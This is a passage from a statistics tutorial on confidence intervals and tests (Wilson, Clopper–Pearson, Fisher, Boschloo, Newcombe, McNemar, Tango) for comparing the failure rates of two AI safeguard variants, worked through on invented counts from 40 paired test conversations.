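The beta distribution gives both limits directly. Imagine that each conversation draws a random number between 0 and 1 and fails if the number is at most *p*. At least *k* conversations then fail exactly when the *k*-th smallest of the *n* numbers is at most *p*. The *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, so the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of that distribution. The same argument for the upper limit gives

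*p_L* = 2.5% quantile of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1),
*p_U* = 97.5% quantile of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

In a spreadsheet, A's lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, 12, 29) and its upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, 13, 28). The lower limit is 0 if there are no failures, and the upper limit is 1 if every conversation is a failure.

Statisticians call this interval exact, a word for which Fay and Hunsberger (2019) list at least four meanings in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*. Here it means that the coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. The coverage is usually higher, because failures come in whole numbers. If the true rate is 10%, for example, the probability of eight or more failures in 40 is 4.2%, and the probability of nine or more is 1.5%. No count cuts off exactly 2.5%, so the method uses the one that cuts off 1.5%. Something similar happens at the other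 end, so the coverage is 97.0%. Guaranteeing at least 95% coverage at every possible rate makes the interval wider than it would otherwise need to be.

### Wilson, Jeffreys and the normal interval

The Wilson interval gives up the guarantee and aims for coverage close to 95%. It uses the normal approximation, but with a different standard error from the usual interval. The usual interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate *p̂*. Wilson's method calculates it from the rate under consideration, and keeps every *p* for which

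(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. Solving this quadratic inequality for *p* gives the limits

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval is now centred on (*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) instead of *p̂*. This is almost the proportion you would get by adding two failures and two successes to the data. The centre moves from 30% to 31.8% for A and from 12.5% to 15.8% for B.

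The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), which gives the posterior Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½), and the interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the posterior to the 97.5% quantile. The posterior's parameters are halfway between those of the two beta distributions in the Clopper–Pearson interval, so the Jeffreys interval is a little shorter at both ends.

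| 95% interval | A, 12 of 40 | B, 5 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 16.6% to 46.5% | 4.2% to 26.8% |
| Wilson | 18.1% to 45.4% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| Jeffreys | 17.6% to 45.2% | 4.9% to 25.2% |
| Normal | 15.8% to 44.2% | 2.3% to 22.7% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for A, but for B the normal interval stands out because both of its limits are too low. It is about as wide as the Jeffreys interval, so comparing widths alone would not reveal the problem.

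The reason lies in how the normal interval estimates its own error. A sample that happens to contain few failures gives a low estimate and also a small standard error. The interval is then too short precisely when the estimate is too low. If the true rate is 10%, the following counts in 40 conversations lead to an interval that contains it:

| Method | Failure counts that lead to a correct interval | Coverage |
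|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1 to 8 | 97.0% |
| Wilson | 1 to 7 | 94.3% |
| Normal | 2 to 9 | 91.4% |

The normal interval also misses mostly on one side. It lies entirely below the true failure rate in 8.0% of experiments and entirely above it in 0.5%. An interval that is too low is dangerous for a safeguard because it leads the developer to conclude that the safeguard fails less often than it does.

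A larger sample does not always improve coverage. With 50 conversations and the same true rate, the coverage of the normal interval falls to 87.9%, because the interval computed from two failures no longer contains the true rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes this erratic coverage and warns against relying on textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe. It recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. The Agresti–Coull interval applies the normal formula after adding roughly two failures and two successes to the data.

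Wilson's interval is also less reliable when failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is just under 0.44%, a single failure in 40 conversations puts the whole interval above it, and coverage drops to about 84%. This error is on the cautious side, since the interval overstates the failure rate, but Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee about very rare failures.

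### No failures at all

A good safeguard may hold in all 40 conversations. The normal interval is then useless, since it shrinks to a single point, but the correct calculation is short. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 40 conversations, the bound is 7.2%. A safeguard that fails in one of every 14 conversations would still show no failures in such a test about 5% of the time.

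The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*. It works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. For 40 conversations, the rule gives 7.5%. By the same rule, showing that a safeguard fails in fewer than 1% of conversations requires about 300 conversations with no failures, and showing that it fails in fewer than 0.1% requires about 3,000.

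The one-sided bound is appropriate when the only question is how high the failure rate might be. In a table next to two-sided intervals, it would make the variant without failures look better than the others, because the bound puts all its permitted error on one side. For 0 failures in 40 conversations, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 0 to 8.8%, and Wilson's upper limit is also 8.8%.

### How the normal interval performs in small evaluations

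The normal interval remains common in AI evaluation, partly because respected guidance recommends it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the test questions as sampled rather than fixed and derives the interval Anthropic recommends, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For two models with separate results, he calculates the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. He argues that bootstrapping is unnecessary in simple cases, since the central limit theorem applies when the scores have finite variance and there are many questions.

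Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested this advice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating small evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals for every data set with several methods, at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and measured each method's coverage. They repeated the procedure five times, and coverage varied by only about 0.1 percentage points.

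With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, the coverage expected from ±1.78 standard errors rather than ±1.96. Coverage was lower with fewer questions. The bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples per data set, also fell short, as expected, because resampling a data set without failures can never produce a failure. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated level at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

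The simulation averages over all success rates, most of which are far from 0% and 100%, where the normal interval is at its worst. Safeguards usually have rates close to one of these extremes, so the average coverage of 92.5% overstates how well the normal interval works for them. With a true failure rate of 5% and 100 conversations, the normal interval's coverage is only 87.7%, compared with 96.6% for Wilson's.

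The other feature, which favours the Bayesian method, is that the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two match, Bayesian intervals must have the correct average coverage, so their success in the main experiment is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* addresses this in an appendix, with further simulations that keep the uniform prior but cluster the true rates around a half, five sixths or one sixth. The Bayesian intervals then became too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Wide intervals are a much milder fault than the one the paper found in the normal method.

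Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova deliberately named no sample size above which the normal interval becomes safe, because that threshold depends on the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. They argue that the alternatives have no practical drawback. Wilson's interval takes one line of code, and with thousands of observations it gives practically the same answer as the normal interval.

### Testing whether the failure rates differ

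A has seven more failures than B. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on the failure rate the two variants share, which the hypothesis of equal rates does not specify. If that rate were 1%, a gap of seven would be almost impossible, but at 50% it would be fairly ordinary.

Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by taking the total number of failures as given. There were 17 failures in 80 conversations. If the variant made no difference, the same 17 conversations would have failed anyway, and the random assignment alone decided how many of them went to A. The probability that A received exactly *x* of them is

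C(40, *x*) × C(40, 17 − *x*) / C(80, 17),

which does not depend on the common failure rate. The probability that A received 12 or more is 4.97%. Because the developer would also have been interested in a gap in B's disfavour, the two-sided p-value doubles this to 0.099.

Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the stated 5%. This happens because failures are counted in whole numbers, so the p-value changes in jumps. With 17 failures in total, a split of 12 to 5 has a p-value of 0.099, and a split of 13 to 4 has a p-value of 0.027. A developer who requires a p-value below 0.05 therefore needs a split of at least 13 to 4. The actual risk of a false alarm is then 2.7%, about half of what the developer was willing to accept, and the test is less likely to detect a real difference than it would be at the full 5%.

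In theory, a test could bring the risk of a false positive to exactly 5% by rejecting borderline results at random with a suitable probability. Nobody does this because two analysts with identical data could reach opposite decisions. In Fay and Hunsberger's example of 1 success in 6 against 7 in 9, the randomized test at the one-sided 2.5% level rejects 70.3% of the time, so two analysts would disagree with a probability of 41.7%.

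Barnard's test does not fix the total number of failures. With 40 conversations per variant, there are 41 × 41 = 1,681 possible pairs of failure counts. The analyst ranks these pairs by how strongly they suggest a difference, for example by the difference in rates divided by its standard error. The analyst then assumes that both variants have the same failure rate and adds up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is the largest such sum over all common rates from 0 to 1. This guarantees that the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% whatever the common rate is. Because the test considers all 1,681 pairs instead of only those that add up to 17, the possible p-values lie closer together and the actual risk comes closer to 5%.

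Boschloo's test is the same calculation with Fisher's p-value as the ranking. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's. Fisher's p-value of 0.099 means that the probability of a p-value that small is at most 9.9%, and Boschloo's test replaces this upper limit with the actual worst-case probability. For the invented counts, Boschloo's p-value is about 0.06.

| Test of 12/40 against 5/40 | Two-sided p-value | Limits false alarms to 5% |
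|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.099 | Yes |
| Boschloo | about 0.06 | Yes |
| Barnard, ranked by standardized difference | about 0.06 | Yes |
| Fisher with mid-p | 0.063 | Usually |
| Normal, common standard error | 0.056 | No |
| Normal, separate standard errors | 0.050 | No |

The mid-p version of Fisher's test counts only half the probability of the observed result and the full probability of more extreme ones. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Fay and Hunsberger report earlier calculations in which the risk stayed within that limit for 90% to 95% of 3,125 combinations of sample size and failure rate.

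Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about whether to condition on the total number of failures. Supporters argue that the total gives almost no information about which variant is better, so it should be treated as fixed, like the number of conversations. Frank Yates defended this view in 1984 and added that the other tests' power advantage comes mainly from a fixation on the 5% threshold, and that people should report the p-value itself instead. Barnard, who had invented the unconditional test, came to agree with him.

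For a comparison of safeguards, the argument against Fisher's test seems stronger. The developer fixed the number of conversations but not the total number of failures, which would vary if the experiment were repeated. Decisions about which safeguard to ship also tend to involve a threshold, even if statisticians object to one. With so few conversations, using only half of the permitted false-positive rate makes a real difference much harder to detect. Fisher's test was once the only practical choice because the alternatives took too long to compute, but computing time is no longer a problem.

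Unconditional tests have oddities too. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 5 successes in 9 for one group and 7 in 7 for the other, where one such test has a p-value of 0.0496. Another success in the second group, making it 8 in 8, ought to strengthen the evidence, but the p-value rises to 0.0510. A larger sample can also reduce power. If the true success rates are 40% and 90%, the test detects the difference 61.9% of the time with groups of 9 and 7, but only 53.7% of the time with groups of 9 and 8. These effects are small with 40 conversations per variant, but they are a good reason not to read much into whether a p-value is 0.049 or 0.051.

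### Intervals for the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be, so the developer also needs an interval. The normal interval for the difference is 17.5 ± 17.5 percentage points, with a lower limit just below zero. It has the same faults as the normal interval for a single rate. If neither variant failed at all, it would run from 0 to 0, as if the two failure rates were known to be equal.

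Robert Newcombe proposed a better interval in 1998, which combines the two Wilson intervals. Let *l* and *u* be the Wilson limits for each variant, and *d* the observed difference *p̂*_A − *p̂*_B. The limits are

lower = *d* − √((*p̂*_A − *l*_A)² + (*u*_B − *p̂*_B)²),
upper = *d* + √((*u*_A − *p̂*_A)² + (*p̂*_B − *l*_B)²).

The lower limit assumes that A is better than it looked and B is worse, so it uses the distance from A's rate down to its lower limit, 11.9 points, and from B's rate up to its upper limit, 13.6 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 18.1 points, and subtracting this from the observed difference gives a lower limit of −0.6 points. The upper limit, calculated in the same way from distances of 15.4 and 7.0 points, is 34.5 points. If each variant had held in all 40 of its conversations, Newcombe's interval would run from −8.8 to 8.8 points.

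The Miettinen–Nurminen interval applies Wilson's idea to the difference between two failure rates. For each candidate difference, the analyst finds the two rates that are that far apart and best fit the counts, then calculates the standard error from them. The interval includes the candidate if it is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference. For a candidate difference of zero, the best-fitting common rate is 17/80, or 21.25%, and the standard error is 9.2 points, including a small correction for sample size. The observed difference of 17.5 points is 1.90 standard errors from zero, so the interval includes zero. It runs from −0.6 to 35.2 points.

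The Newcombe and Miettinen-Nurminen intervals are approximate. An exact unconditional interval extends Barnard's test from a difference of zero to every other possible difference. For each difference, the analyst considers all pairs of failure rates that produce it and finds the highest probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The analyst excludes the difference if this probability is below 2.5% in either direction. The resulting interval has at least 95% coverage.

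Many rankings are possible, so there are many such intervals, and statisticians keep proposing new ones. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) looks for nearly the best exact interval in small samples. *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) describes one that requires only the two sample sizes and the observed difference. This is convenient when a report omits the rates, but 12 failures against 5 then gets the same interval as 24 against 17, although counts near the middle of the range are much more variable. The interval has to be wide enough for the second case, so it is probably wider than necessary for safeguards that rarely fail.

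Fay and Hunsberger advise against aiming for the shortest possible interval. A higher confidence level should never give a tighter limit, but one method that aims for the shortest interval can do this. For the difference between 2 in 7 and 2 in 5, its lower limit is −46.7 points at 95% confidence and −44.2 points at 96%.

Analysts who prefer Fisher's test can use the melded interval, which excludes zero exactly when the two-sided Fisher p-value, calculated by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value, is below 0.05. The method draws random values from the beta distributions behind the Clopper–Pearson limits and combines them conservatively. For the lower limit, it subtracts draws from Beta(6, 35), used for B's upper limit, from draws from Beta(12, 29), used for A's lower limit, and takes the 2.5% quantile of the differences. For the invented counts, the interval is about −2.8 to 36.7 points.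 Extensive calculations support the claim that its coverage is always at least 95%, but this has not been rigorously proved.

| Method | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0 to 35.0 |
| Newcombe | −0.6 to 34.5 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | −0.6 to 35.2 |
| Melded (matches Fisher's test) | −2.8 to 36.7 |

All four lead to much the same practical conclusion. B may have up to 35 fewer failures per 100 conversations than A, or it may be no better.

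An interval for the odds ratio is less useful with such small numbers. The usual one, from Fisher's test, has no upper limit if one variant never fails. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, this interval was infinitely wide in 17% of data sets with 10 questions per model and in 6.5% of those with 30. Infinitely wide intervals will be more common with safeguards, because a safeguard that fails in 5% of conversations has a 21% chance of having no failures in 30.

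### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Requiring that two variants' separate intervals not overlap, as many readers do, is too strict a test for a difference. If A had failed in 14 conversations instead of 12, its Wilson interval would run from 22.1% to 50.5% and overlap with B's interval of 5.5% to 26.1%. Yet Fisher's test, the most conservative one in the table above, would give a p-value of 0.034, and Newcombe's interval for the difference would run from 3.8 to 39.5 points.

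Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the variants is significant, because independent errors partly cancel. The normal intervals stop overlapping when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE is the standard error. The difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. If the two standard errors are equal, waiting for the intervals to separate requires a difference 41% larger than necessary, which is equivalent to using a p-value threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlap is not evidence that the variants are equal.

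Another common shortcut is to check whether B's observed rate lies inside A's interval. This errs in the opposite direction because it ignores the uncertainty about B. B's 12.5% is below A's Wilson interval, which starts at 18.1%, but the difference is not significant in any of the tests above.

### The Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that B is better than A, which the p-values above do not, but it requires a prior. With a uniform prior for each failure rate, the posterior is Beta(13, 29) for A and Beta(6, 36) for B. The analyst draws many random values from each posterior and subtracts B's from A's in pairs. A has the higher failure rate in 97% of the pairs, so the probability that B is better is about 97%. The middle 95% of the differences run from −0.7 to 34.0 points, which is close to Newcombe's interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends this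 method for small comparisons, and in its simulations the intervals had nearly the stated coverage at every sample size.

The sample code there uses 2,000 draws. That is too few for a borderline case, because the lower limit varies by about half a point between runs and will occasionally land above zero by chance. A million draws take less than a second and remove the problem.

Fisher's one-sided test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with an unusual prior, as Patricia Altham showed in 1969. The prior adds one imaginary success to A's results and one imaginary failure to B's, and nothing else. The posteriors for the failure rates are then Beta(12, 29) for A and Beta(6, 35) for B, and the probability that A's failure rate is lower is 4.97%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. The test is therefore biased against concluding that B is better by one conversation in each group, which is noticeable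 in groups of 40 but would not be in groups of 1,000.

The choice of prior affects the estimated size of the difference more than its direction. A developer whose earlier safeguards failed in about 10% of conversations might use a Beta(2, 18) prior for both variants, which is equivalent to having already seen 2 failures in 20 conversations with each. With this prior, the probability that B is better falls only from 97% to 96%, but the average estimate of the difference falls from 16.7 to 11.7 percentage points, and the upper limit falls from 34 to about 25.

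Independent uniform priors are not neutral either, because they imply that the developer expects the variants' failure rates to differ by 33 percentage points on average before any test. That is implausible if B's system prompt differs from A's by only one sentence. A prior that ties the two rates together would be more realistic and would pull the estimated difference towards zero, but the developer has to decide how strongly to tie them, and a reviewer may disagree. When others have to accept the result, it is best to report it under the uniform priors as well as under any informative prior.

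### Which method to choose

Wilson's interval is a good default for the failure rate of one variant. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on one of the interval's limits, as when a developer promises that a safeguard fails in fewer than 5% of conversations, because an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm there than one that misses the true rate too often.

For the difference, Newcombe's interval should be the main result. It needs only the two Wilson intervals, works with zero failures and stays between −100 and 100 points. The formula fits in a few lines, and the Python package statsmodels includes both it and the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, although Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova set Newcombe's interval aside as hard to implement and missing from standard libraries. If a decision also requires a p-value, Boschloo's test has the same guarantee as Fisher's test and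 more power, and the Python library SciPy has a function for it. Fisher's test is still acceptable. A significant result from it is convincing, but a non-significant one, such as the p-value of 0.099 here, may be partly due to the test being conservative.

Fay and Hunsberger put more weight on guarantees and on agreement between the test and the interval. They recommend exact unconditional methods for power, or Fisher's test with the melded interval for speed. Their approach is the better choice when a regulator or customer will hold the developer to the result, and their R package exact2x2 calculates all of these. They also warn that the standard Fisher functions in R and SAS calculate the p-value and the interval by different methods, so one can indicate a significant difference when the other does not. When A and B have equal numbers of conversations, both methods give the same p-value.

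The developer should choose a test before seeing the counts. The six tests give p-values from 0.050 to 0.099 for the same 17 failures, and with one failure more or less, some p-values would be below 0.05 and others above it. Someone who tries all six tests and reports the smallest p-value no longer has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

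## Intervals and tests when both variants face the same scenarios

In the invented data, A and B were tested on the same 40 scenarios. This makes the comparison more precise, because a hard scenario counts against both variants rather than only the one that happened to receive it.

### How much pairing gains

Score each conversation 1 if the safeguard fails and 0 if it holds, and let *A* and *B* be the two scores from one scenario. The variance of their difference is

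var(*A* − *B*) = var(*A*) + var(*B*) − 2 cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is zero when the variants face separate scenarios, but it is usually positive when they share scenarios, because those that make one variant fail tend to make the other fail too. In the invented data, both variants fail in 4 of 40 scenarios, or 10%. If the outcomes were unrelated, both would fail in only 0.3 × 0.125 = 3.75% of scenarios. The covariance is the difference between these figures, 0.0625. The two variances add up to 0.319, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.194. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is therefore 7.0 percentage points instead of 8.9. Without pairing, the developer would need about 66 scenarios for each variant to get a standard error of 7.0 points.

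The same variance follows from the discordant scenarios. Let *b* be the number of scenarios in which only A fails, *c* the number in which only B fails, and *n* the number of scenarios. The difference *A* − *B* is 1 in *b* scenarios, −1 in *c* scenarios and 0 in all others, so its variance is (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)². The totals alone do not determine it. All four of these invented results have 12 failures for A and 5 for B in 40 scenarios:

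| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error | Exact paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 9.9 points | 0.143 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 8.6 points | 0.092 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7.0 points | 0.039 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 6.0 points | 0.016 |

Someone who publishes only the totals of a paired test therefore leaves out what readers need to check the result.

In the first row, the variants fail in entirely different scenarios, so the covariance is negative and the standard error is larger than the unpaired formula gives. This can happen when a new system prompt fixes one weakness and introduces another. The analyst still has to use the paired formula, because the unpaired one understates the standard error.

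Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, describes where the covariance comes from. In his medical examples, one patient receives two treatments, and the two responses are independent once the patient's characteristics are fixed, just as conversations are independent given their scenario. The covariance is then *r*σ_Aσ_B, where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two variants' failure rates across scenarios and *r* is the correlation between those rates. Dividing by the standard deviations of single outcomes gives

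corr(*A*, *B*) = *r* × √(ρ_A ρ_B),

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the intraclass correlations of the two variants. This puts a ceiling on what pairing can achieve. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, the correlation between the paired outcomes cannot exceed 0.5, even if exactly the same scenarios are hard for both variants. With equal failure rates, pairing would then halve the variance at best. The correlation in the invented data is 0.41.

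### What two paired conversations have in common

Running A and B with the same random seed does little to match their conversations more closely. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a language model uses to pick its words, but the two system prompts give the chatbot different word probabilities, so the same random number can select different words. Once the first replies differ, the simulated user answers them differently, and the conversations diverge. Equal seeds do no harm, but the analyst should treat the two conversations as Tango treats two responses from one patient, as separate random outcomes that share only their starting point.

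Each pair consists of two whole conversations rather than matching turns, because A's fourth reply and B's fourth reply answer different messages. A developer could make the turns match by replaying the user's messages from A's conversation to B, but the user would then no longer react to what B says.

Suppose variant B is variant A plus an output filter that either blocks a reply or leaves it unchanged. If the system reproduces its output exactly from a seed and both variants use the same seed, their conversations are identical up to the first blocked reply. Their outcomes are then much more strongly correlated than if they shared only the scenario, so pairing helps more.

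### A test that uses only the discordant scenarios

The two variants have the same failure rate exactly when "only A fails" is as likely as "only B fails". Scenarios in which both fail or both hold favour neither variant, so McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant scenarios, in which exactly one variant fails, and treats their number as given. If the failure rates are equal, each discordant scenario is like a fair coin toss, and the number in which only B fails follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

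The invented data have nine discordant scenarios. A alone fails in eight of them and B alone fails in one. If A and B were equally likely to be the one that fails in each, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. B never fails alone in one of these outcomes and fails alone exactly once in nine, so the one-sided p-value is 10/512, or 0.0195. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gave 0.099 for the same totals.

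The mid-p version, which gives the observed split half weight, is 2 × (1 + 4.5)/512 = 0.021.

With five or fewer discordant scenarios, the exact test can't reach 0.05, whether the developer ran 10 scenarios or 1,000. The most extreme result with five is five to nothing, which has a two-sided p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. Six to nothing gives 0.031, a value the mid-p test already reaches at five to nothing. Comparisons of good safeguards will often run into this limit. If two variants disagree in 10% of scenarios, a comparison with 40 scenarios has a 79% chance of producing five or fewer discordant ones.

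Even above the minimum, the exact test is conservative. With nine discordant scenarios, 8 to 1 is significant, and the risk of a false alarm is 3.9%. With eight, 7 to 1 has a p-value of 0.070, so only 8 to 0 is significant, and the risk drops to 0.8%.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, measured how much this matters. They calculated false-alarm rates by going through every possible table of results, so their figures contain no simulation noise. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and strength of association. The table shows the false-alarm rates at a nominal level of 5%:

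| Test | Average, 35 to 60 pairs | Average, all sizes | Highest, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.1% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Exact unconditional | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.95% |
| Normal approximation | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The normal approximation divides *b* − *c* by √(*b* + *c*). For the invented data this is 7/3, giving a p-value of 0.020. The test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by much. The unconditional test also uses the concordant pairs. It is computed over all possible tables with *n* pairs and takes the worst case over the unknown rate of discordance, as Barnard's test does over the common failure rate. The mid-p test does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, but its rate stayed below 5% in every combination.

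The exact test is conservative, so it needs more pairs. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p test and 42 for the normal approximation. These are averages over several settings, and Fagerland and colleagues warn against using them to plan a study. The averages give extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, which they consider untypical of real studies, but this weighting is fairly appropriate for safeguards that rarely fail. They also advise against reporting the exact test in any situation. That is a little harsh, since the test guarantees a limit on the false positive rate and anyone can check it by hand, but the mid-p test is a better default.

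### Intervals for the paired difference

The normal interval for the paired difference is 17.5 ± 1.96 × 7.0 points, or 3.8 to 31.2. The normal method has its usual fault here, because the interval shrinks to the single point zero if no scenario is discordant.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, repair it with a small adjustment. The analyst adds one imaginary scenario in which only A fails and one in which only B fails:

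*p*₁ = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2), *p*₂ = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The interval is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √([*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]/(*n* + 2)).

For the invented data, *p*₁ is 9/42 and *p*₂ is 2/42. Their difference is 16.7 points, with a standard error of 7.5 points and an interval from 2.0 to 31.3 points. The adjustment pulls the centre slightly towards zero, which makes the method less likely to find a difference. With 40 scenarios and no discordant ones, the interval is −6.6 to 6.6 points.

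Tango's interval works like Wilson's. It keeps every candidate difference δ for which the statistic

*Z* = (*b* − *c* − *n*δ)/√(*n*[2*q* + δ(1 − δ)])

lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Here *q* is the probability that only B fails, estimated under the assumption that the true difference is δ. It is the larger root of the quadratic equation

2*n* × *q*² + [(2*n* − *b* + *c*)δ − *b* − *c*] × *q* − *c*δ(1 − δ) = 0.

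A spreadsheet can search for the two values of δ at which *Z* reaches its limits. For the invented data they are 3.5 and 32.9 points.

Tango designed the method to test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than an acceptable margin. A developer who wants to replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one has the same question. If the margin is 10 points and the test is one-sided at 5%, 25 scenarios are enough to conclude that the cheaper safeguard is within the margin, as long as both safeguards have the same outcome in every scenario.

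Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, extends his method for separate groups. It again combines the two Wilson intervals, but subtracts a term for the correlation between the outcomes. The lower limit is

*d* − √(*x*² − 2φ*xy* + *y*²),

where *d* is the observed difference, *x* the distance from A's rate down to its lower Wilson limit, and *y* the distance from B's rate up to its upper one. The upper limit uses the other two distances. The correlation φ includes a correction that reduces it in small samples: half the number of scenarios comes off the numerator, which may not fall below zero. For the invented data,

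φ = (4 × 27 − 8 × 1 − 20)/√(12 × 28 × 5 × 35) = 0.33,

compared with 0.41 before the correction. The distances are 11.9 and 13.6 points for the lower limit, as in the calculation for separate scenarios, and the interval is 2.7 to 32.2 points. Unlike the Bonett–Price and Tango intervals, it depends on how the concordant scenarios divide into those where both variants fail and those where both hold.

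| Method | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal, paired | 3.8 to 31.2 |
| Bonett–Price | 2.0 to 31.3 |
| Tango | 3.5 to 32.9 |
| Newcombe, paired | 2.7 to 32.2 |
| Newcombe, ignoring the pairing | −0.6 to 34.5 |

All the paired intervals exclude zero. The evidence that B is better is now fairly good, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

The table omits a method that an analyst might use after McNemar's exact test. It takes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of discordant scenarios in which only A fails (8 of 9) and converts it into a difference by assuming that exactly 9 in 40 scenarios are discordant. This gives an interval of 0.8 to 22.4 points. The upper limit can never exceed 22.5 points here, because the method ignores uncertainty about how common discordant scenarios are. Newcombe calculated the coverage of this and nine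 other methods at 9,100 randomly chosen settings with 10 to 100 pairs. The median true difference was 6.8 points, about what a modest improvement to a safeguard might achieve. The Clopper–Pearson method, though called exact, averaged 78% coverage. The normal interval averaged 85%. Newcombe's own interval averaged 97%, with a minimum of 90%, but without the correction to φ its coverage fell as low as 64%.

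### When the test and the interval disagree

Suppose A alone had failed in seven scenarios instead of eight, with everything else unchanged. Two correct calculations would then disagree. The exact test would give a p-value of 0.070, which is not significant, but the Bonett–Price interval would run from 0.2 to 28.4 points, which excludes zero.

The same conflict arises in real data. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had overreactive airways only after the transplant, and one had them only before. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The Bonett–Price interval for the increase in the proportion of children with overreactive airways runs from 1.3 to 50.8 percentage points.

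The two methods conflict partly because they are designed to do different things. The exact test keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% in every case, and usually far below it, while the interval is designed to have coverage close to 95%. Making the interval more cautious removes most of the conflict. *Paired contrasts*, part of the documentation for the R package ratesci, uses the children's data as its example. It lists eight intervals with a continuity adjustment, which widens them to allow for counts being whole numbers, and six of the eight include zero.

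The methods also use different standard errors. A test calculates the standard error as if the true difference were zero, while the normal interval uses the observed difference. In the invented data, the observed difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero by the first calculation and 2.5 by the second. Tango's interval avoids this inconsistency. At δ = 0, its statistic becomes (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), as in the normal version of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant at 5%. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* makes the same point about tests against a margin by pairing Tango's interval with a test built on the same function. That interval and test use only complete pairs, so if one conversation of a pair breaks off, the whole scenario drops out of the analysis.

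The developer should therefore choose the interval and the test together, in advance. The mid-p test pairs well with the Bonett–Price interval, and the normal-approximation version of McNemar's test with Tango's. If the test and interval still disagree, the p-value is close to 0.05 and one limit of the interval is close to zero, so the evidence is borderline whichever result the developer prefers.

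### Simulations with AI evaluations

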